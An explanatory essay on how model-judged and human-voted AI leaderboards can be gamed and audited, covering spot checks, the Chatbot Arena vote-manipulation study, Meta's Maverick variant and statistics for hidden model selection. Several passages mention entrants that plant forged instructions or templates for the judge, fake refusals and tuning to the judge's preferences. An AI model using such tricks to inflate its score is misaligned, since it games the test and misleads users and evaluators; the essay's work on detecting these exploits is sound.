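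An entrant beyond that threshold should get a second random sample of perhaps 200 new prompts with different raters, and the operator should mark its score as provisional until those ratings are in. Only the second sample should be used to estimate the gap, since the first triggered the check partly because it was extreme. If the gap persists, someone should read the answers. Forged instructions to the judge justify removing the entrant. A style that the judge overrates doesn't prove bad intent, so publishing the corrected score is fairer.

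A 10-point threshold will miss smaller exploits. Lowering it to 5 points without causing more false alarms would take about 360 ratings per entrant. Even then, an exploit worth exactly 5 points would trigger a check only half the time.

Spot checks also can't show which of two closely matched entrants is better. If two honest entrants are 2 points apart and people rate each on different prompts, it would take about 3,400 ratings per entrant to tell which is better. Using the same prompts for both would reduce that number, as would using the judge's verdicts alongside the human ratings, but it would still be a large project.

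Some leaderboards set an absolute standard instead, such as a serious error in no more than 10% of answers. The operator can't apply 10% directly to the judge's count, because the judge makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold with two rates estimated from human labels:

adjusted threshold = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × standard

If the judge detects 80% of serious errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of good answers, the threshold becomes 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%. The operator should act only when the share of answers the judge flags exceeds this threshold by more than chance and uncertainty in the two rates could explain. The rates must also be accurate for the entrant being judged, since an exploit works by lowering the detection rate.

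### Are people a better standard?

Human raters can also prefer a confident, well-formatted answer to a correct one. They disagree with each other, and someone who wants a higher rank can try to influence them.

Simple disagreement is the least serious of these problems. If raters differ at random, the ratings become noisier, but the errors average out as the operator adds prompts. The operator can also compare the judge with the raters' level of agreement. In one industrial benchmark discussed in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), human experts' agreement was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect, while the judge's was only 0.61 on the same 30 tasks.

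Human ratings can also show that a judge distinguishes fewer levels of quality than its scale offers. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that it distinguished only about three levels, so a score of 8 rather than 7 was weak evidence of a better answer.

A shared preference for style is harder to deal with because adding raters won't remove it, and statistical corrections such as length control can't fully solve it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a judge compares individual answers, its verdicts alone can't show whether it favors elaborate answers or those answers are better, because both explanations predict the same verdicts. A leaderboard has more data because each entrant gives longer and shorter answers to many prompts, but longer answers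 may still be better for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues' solution is to present the same content in two styles. GPT-4o mini preferred the more elaborate version every time, although it penalized obvious filler. They tested only models, but an operator can mix the same pairs in with the answers that people rate. If people also choose the elaborate version every time, the operator needs better instructions or different raters. Giving raters more time, sources to check facts against, and prompts from their own field should also help.

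Human raters can also be an impractical standard. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executive decisions, warns that a new group of experts would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes harder over time, as the original experts stop being available. Mixing some old answers into each new round would at least show whether the new raters are stricter.

#### Manipulated votes

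Open voting is the easiest kind of human rating to manipulate. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena. The site keeps the models anonymous, but the researchers could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote an answer. An attacker could then vote for a favorite model whenever it appeared, or against a competitor. If the site had no defenses, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

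The real site already had some defenses, including bot protection, limits on voting speed, and detection of malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on more, such as requiring a login, and estimate that these make an attack substantially more expensive. The result shows how reliable an undefended vote would be, and it isn't evidence that anyone had manipulated the real rankings.

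A spot check is much harder to attack in this way because the operator recruits the raters and decides what they see, so a developer would have to find and bribe them. A more likely problem is that paid raters save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better, which would bring the judge's errors back into the human ratings. To catch this, the operator can include a few pairs in which an attractive answer is clearly wrong, and drop raters who keep choosing the wrong answer.

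These objections are good reasons to run a spot check carefully, but human ratings are still better evidence than the judge's. Careful ratings by informed people measure target quality directly, and people are much less likely to be fooled by forged templates or fake refusals.

### Tests with known answers

An operator can avoid both judges and raters by testing entrants on tasks with known answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) questioned the leaderboards of the time by comparing eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena with their scores on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of such tasks.

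| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena and HELM | 0.68 |
| Chatbot Arena and LiveBench | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and LiveBench | 0.51 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and HELM | 0.40 |

Human votes matched the tests better than the model judge did, but not closely. Eight models are too few for precise correlations. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a judge is wrong, because a model can write a better travel post without knowing more facts.

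In a more informative experiment, they edited a model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by only 13%. Having another model rewrite the answers in a sarcastic tone, with the facts intact, lowered it by 96%, and making them concise lowered it by 63%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which is now very old, so current judges may do better. An operator can cheaply repeat the experiment to find out.

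Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate qualities such as style and correctness separately. The style ratings predicted the overall verdict almost perfectly, and the correctness ratings predicted it less well. This is weaker evidence that style drives the verdicts, because a judge that scores an answer highly overall, for any reason, may also give it a high style rating.

"Style Outweighs Substance" introduces SOS-Bench, an alternative to model-judged benchmarks that combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. A leaderboard for open-ended writing can't replace its prompts with such tests, but it can include some requirements that a program can check. For example, MT-Bench includes a task to rewrite a blog post about Hawaii so that every sentence starts with A. A few lines of code can check that requirement, though not whether the post is enjoyable. If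 a model rises quickly in the judge's rankings while failing more of these checks, human raters should review a larger sample of its responses.

For AI agents, programs can check much more. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues describe a checker that compares an agent's actions with steps written by people. In a test on 450 runs labeled by hand, 99% of the runs it accepted were good, and it accepted 95% of the good runs. They argue that every leaderboard should have at least one component that doesn't depend on a judge, because otherwise nobody can notice when the judge drifts.

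### Do ranks predict results in use?

Someone choosing a model wants to know how it will perform in their own work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging rankings by their "predictive validity", meaning how well the order on the leaderboard's tasks predicts the order on other tasks. It suggests three tests of increasing difficulty:

1. Hold back a random part of the tasks and check whether the ranking is the same there.
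2. Rank the systems on some kinds of task and test them on another kind, for example on pumps after ranking them on cooling units.
3. Reword the tasks without changing what they ask, or add irrelevant details.

By the paper's own criterion, its concern is refuted if the rankings correlate at 0.85 or higher in most of these tests, because ordinary leaderboards would then be predicting well enough.

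The existing evidence is mixed. One cited study found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 among the rankings from six agent benchmarks, which suggests that a system's rank on one is sometimes a poor guide to its rank on another. Some of the other evidence concerns scores rather than ranks. On one industrial benchmark, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the vague wording of real operators. This drop is a good reason to distrust the 80.6%, but the order would stay the same if every system fell by a similar amount. The paper also cites ImageNet as a case where ranks fell, although Recht and colleagues found that the order hardly changed.

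If the leaderboard's model judge also scored all three tests, an entrant with a general exploit would pass them. The new tasks therefore need human ratings, programmatic checks or real outcomes.

Data on real outcomes would be the best evidence, but it is the hardest to find. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking rankings to outcomes such as how often human operators overrule a deployed system or how many incidents it prevents.

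A company can collect some of this evidence itself by randomly assigning incoming requests to two models from its shortlist and recording how often staff use each model's answers unchanged. This takes many requests. If staff use 62% of one model's answers unchanged and 58% of the other's, with 1,000 requests each, the 4-point gap is less than two standard errors. Checking a whole leaderboard is harder because each system provides only one data point. With ten systems and a measured correlation of 0.7 between rank and results, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

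The company should also choose an outcome that a pleasant style can't easily improve. Staff may accept a confident answer as readily as a judge does, so the number of errors that are found a month later is a better measure than immediate approval.

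## Setting rules for submissions and reporting

Unlike a company that tests two models on its own requests, someone reading a public leaderboard may not know whether the ranked version is the one on sale, or how many others the developer scored before choosing it. Submission rules can require developers to disclose this information, but an operator can enforce only some of those rules.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

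Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and published scores only for models that became public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta was testing 27 unreleased models there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks.

In early April, Meta's new Maverick model took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes users as confused, because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. In a response reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena also published over 2,000 of the contests and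 promised to rank the released version too. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later said that tuning a version to rank near the top had been "relatively easy" and that the released model, without this tuning, ranked lower.

Chatbot Arena's votes come from people rather than a model judge, but choosing the highest-scoring variant works with any kind of score. A developer can also submit a special version to any leaderboard. Private testing is harder to control when the judge is public. Meta had to give its variants to the operator, who could count them, but a developer can run AlpacaEval's judge for less than $10 without telling anyone.

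### The critics' proposals and Arena's changes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* makes five recommendations. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, which they acknowledge. The table compares the recommendations with the current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's current policy |
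|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Results for unreleased models stay private, and developers can withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only the limits of the system's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas, but stated reasons for removal, such as a newer version |
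| Show voters the pairs whose order is most uncertain | Public models usually appear equally often, with some adjustments |
| List every model that has been removed | Adopted |

The last recommendation responded to the researchers' finding that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing to voters, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired.

The researchers tested private selection by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the margin of error. It is right, but a developer who can publish the higher score still gains four places without improving the model.

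The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain from testing many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which makes its estimate hard to use. LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points, or 1.6 percentage points of win rate against an equal opponent.

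*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with the operators' objections, distinguishes choosing a lucky variant from choosing a better one. It argues that the advantage from luck fades as new users vote on new prompts, and that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

This defense is weaker for a model-judged leaderboard. With a fixed list of 805 prompts, no new votes arrive, so a score inflated by luck stays inflated until the operator adds prompts. The top-scoring variant may also be the one that benefits most from the judge's errors, and new prompts don't correct those errors.

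LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more models. The researchers had found no private tests by academic groups and suspected that only some developers knew private testing was available.

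In May 2025, LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. In September 2025, LMArena replaced it with a "preliminary" label for any model whose developer had tested it anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also covered cases like Maverick. A developer who wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

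The commitment to publishing data seems to have weakened. The 2025 policy promised to publish all the votes behind the ranking, while the 2026 policy promises only "a fraction of the data".

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Arena still doesn't tell readers how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, offer a way to assess a lead without guessing this number. They calculate how many variants a developer would have had to try for luck to plausibly explain the lead.

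They compare the developer's top-scoring variant with one fixed competitor and ask whether any of the developer's variants is really better. The worst case for a false alarm is that every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, because a worse variant is less likely to get ahead by luck. If each score has random error with a variance of 1, the chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

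average over G of { 1 − [Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))]^k }

Here ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. G is the luck that all the leads share, partly because each lead is measured against the same competitor's score. The variance of G is 1 + ρ − 2β, where β is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's. For a given G, the part in square brackets is the chance that one variant stays below m, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k of them do.

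Yang and Chen then find the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%, and repeat the calculation for different values of ρ to get a curve for each lead. This limit on the number of variants is higher when the variants are more alike, because chance affects the scores of near-copies in mostly the same way.

Yang and Chen's main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests with known answers. That model led the next developer's model by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, they calculate that this lead could survive the following numbers of variants.

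| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Variants the lead can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more |

If the developer had tried five variants, the lead would pass at any of these correlations. If it had tried 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the lead would pass only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. When Yang and Chen treated individual questions as the source of chance, none of the families of related models they measured on comparable scores had correlations that high in every pair. This doesn't show that the developer tried 27 variants, or that its model wasn't better.

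The lowest correlation matters because one unusual variant gives the developer another chance at a high score, even if all the others are near-copies. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. That lead is between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors, compared with about 1.6 for a single model.

#### Measuring how alike the variants are

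The correlation has to be calculated from the score used for the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). Across all the questions together, the variants' results correlated at 0.90. But the ranking score was the plain average of the two test scores, and GSM8K contributed 91% of that average's random error. The variants agreed less on GSM8K, so their ranking scores correlated at only 0.46.

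An operator who used 0.90 would therefore let a lead survive far too many variants. But the correct figure also depends on what is treated as random. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, instead of its individual questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. The weighting problem arises when a leaderboard averages categories of different sizes, but not when it averages one list of prompts.

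#### The audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than a close competitor from another developer. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

This result shows that readers should ignore most single-place differences, but it doesn't undermine a comparison between 1st and 100th place, because adjacent models on a list of nearly 400 are bound to have similar scores. It also shows that hidden variants matter mainly for the few leads large enough to pass an ordinary test. Of the three that passed, the leads in first and third place failed once Yang and Chen allowed for 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. They couldn't use their model to assess the second-place lead, but that lead passed a stricter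 test that makes no assumption about correlation. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every test.

The guarantee applies only if the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. This is a serious limitation for a public judge, because developers can easily check the score after every change and design the next variant in response. The curve also accounts only for luck, so an entrant that exploits the judge could have a lead too large for luck to explain, however many variants it tried.

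### What a submission should disclose

Yang and Chen recommend that operators ask for the number of variants and a record of how the developer fixed the set. A model-judged leaderboard needs more, because the judge can change and entrants can tune their submissions to it.

| Disclosure | Why readers need it | Can the operator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version, full instructions and software version | A different judge or template can move every score | Yes, by rerunning the judge |
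| All answers and individual verdicts | Others can rescore them, search for forged templates and have people rate a sample | Yes |
| The entrant's exact version and settings, including attempts per prompt | The public may be using a different system | Partly, by generating new answers with the public version |
| Number of variants scored with this judge, and whether scores guided later ones | Part of the lead may be luck or judge error | Only if nobody else can run the judge |
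| Any use of the judge or its relatives in training | The entrant may have learned the judge's preferences | Rarely |
| Standard errors, including those of gaps between neighbors | Small gaps may be noise | Yes, from the individual verdicts |
| Who generated the answers and who ran the judge | The developer may have chosen among several runs | Yes, if the operator did both |

Developers should count every variant they scored with the judge, including those they scored on their own computers. Otherwise, a developer could score 50 variants privately, submit one and report only that one. If a developer adjusted the system continually, an exact count may not mean much, and a short description of how the scores guided the work would be more useful.

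The question about training data should cover the judge's answers, its scores, and answers from models trained on its outputs. Developers don't always know where their data came from, so "unknown" should be an acceptable reply. A "yes" shouldn't disqualify a model, but it is a good reason to have people check more of that model's answers.

If the prompts are held out, the operator can store the answers and publish them when it retires the prompts.

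Error bars help only if the ranking takes them into account. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a human-voted leaderboard where a model's rank is one plus the number of higher-scoring models whose confidence intervals don't overlap its own. In September 2025, four models shared third place. A model-judged leaderboard could adopt the same rule, and many of its one-place differences would probably disappear.

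### Self-reported and operator-run entries

AlpacaEval accepts both kinds of entry. For an ordinary one, according to *alpaca eval*, the developer submits the system's configuration, its answers and the judge's verdicts. Anyone can rerun the judge on the answers, which would expose invented verdicts. But the files don't prove that the named system wrote the answers, or rule out that the developer generated several answers to each prompt and kept the winner.

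For a "verified" AlpacaEval entry, one of the maintainers generates the answers and runs the judge, and the new score replaces the developer's own. The maintainers won't evaluate the same model again, so a developer can't request repeated runs until one scores well by chance. The developer also can't pick answers by hand, though the system itself can still make several attempts and keep the best.

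However, the label doesn't show how many variants the developer tried first. It also wouldn't stop an entrant that exploits the judge. A maintainer who ran the null model would get the same cheating answers and roughly the same high score.

A verified result may not apply to the public version of a model. The developer supplies the access keys, and for a commercial model these usually connect to the developer's own servers, which could run a special version. A safer method is to buy access through an ordinary customer account after release and generate the answers again.

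The new answers won't match the old ones word for word, but the win rates should be close. On 805 prompts, a 5-point difference would be about two standard errors if the two runs' errors were independent. An operator who sees a gap that large should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

Scale AI reduces this problem on SEAL Showdown by ranking only publicly available models. It has also committed to displaying every score for at least 30 days and giving 30 days' notice before removing a model. These rules prevent developers from withdrawing a disappointing score as soon as it appears.

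Scale AI also keeps the votes behind its ranking from outsiders and waits 60 days before sharing similar data. Arena shares conversations with developers testing unreleased models, to help improve those models. Scale AI's policy gives developers less to tune on, but outsiders can't recalculate the ranking. On a model-judged leaderboard with a public judge, withholding the data would achieve much less, because developers can produce as many verdicts as they can pay for.

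### An audit trail for the leaderboard

Operators should also disclose information about the leaderboard itself. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the operator did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is more reliable than the rest, developers would report a separate score for it.

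Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and rejected in February 2026 as a measure of leading models. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. It didn't publish which ones, so outsiders can't remove them and recalculate old scores.

These benchmarks check code with programs, so a leaderboard that uses a model judge needs a fuller audit trail than they do. Its operator should also publish the scores the judge gives to deliberately worthless submissions, the usual gap between the judge's ratings and those of human raters, and every change to the judge or its instructions.

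Arena already keeps a public log of changes. In an October 2026 entry, it reported switching from fixed rules to a language model for judging agents' failed commands. It explained that the rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors.

Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time. The old score measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. The new score measures failures per command. Arena reported that many models had moved and promised to recalculate old scores. Because both changes came together, readers can't tell from the new ranking alone how much of the movement came from the judge. An intermediate ranking with the new judge and the old formula would have shown this.

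Ganhotra wants the same standard for the private benchmarks that companies cite when they launch a model. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but disclosed nothing about what the test contained. A developer that advertises a score from its own model judge creates the same problem. Readers should give such a score little weight until someone else can run the test.

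### Who pays, and whom limits favor

Most of these disclosures take developers little effort. Storing answers and verdicts takes some disk space, and calculating standard errors takes seconds. Operator-run evaluation requires more resources, mainly staff time. AlpacaEval's maintainers verify only models in the top five because they lack the resources for more, and the developer pays to generate the answers and run the judge.

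At AlpacaEval's prices, a university group can afford to pay for its own verification. A test in which agents work for hours on each task could cost far more, and requiring every entrant to pay would then favor large companies. The operator could instead charge companies a fee that also covers smaller entrants, but it would then have a conflict of interest, because it would depend on fees from the companies it ranks.

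Large developers have more variants to test, but whether a limit on variants helps small ones depends on who can run the judge. If the judge is public, the limit applies only to official submissions, and any developer can test more variants on its own. If the judge is private, the operator can enforce the limit, but a large company can still train its own imitation of the judge or pay people to compare variants. It would then use its few official submissions on strong candidates, while a small group might need its submissions to find out what works.

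The proposed limit of three variants at a time also doesn't limit the total number tested. A developer who tested three new variants every month would test 36 in a year. An annual limit would cap the total, but the operator would have to decide whether subsidiaries and partner companies count as one developer.

Publishing every private score would discourage developers from hunting for a lucky result, but it could also reveal unreleased products and deter small companies for which an embarrassing score would be a serious setback. A reasonable compromise is to wait until a model is released, then publish how many variants were tested and the range of their scores. Readers would see, for example, that a model scoring 57 was the best of 12 variants and that the others scored between 49 and 56.

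An operator with held-out prompts can deal with lucky scores without asking developers how many variants they tested. Developers can test as many variants as they like on one set of prompts, but then have to choose one for the operator to score once on another set. Only the second score goes on the leaderboard. Yang and Chen suggest using independent data like this as an alternative to correcting for the number of variants. The rule treats large and small developers alike and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, as long as the second set stays secret. It removes the advantage of picking the variant with the luckiest score, but not any advantage from suiting the judge's preferences.

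Some answers, especially about training data, will still depend on what developers choose to admit, so false answers need a penalty. If Arena finds that a ranked model differs from the released one, it removes the model until it can retest it. That may do the company little harm if the launch publicity is already over. A permanent note beside the developer's later entries would be harder to ignore and would take little work to add.
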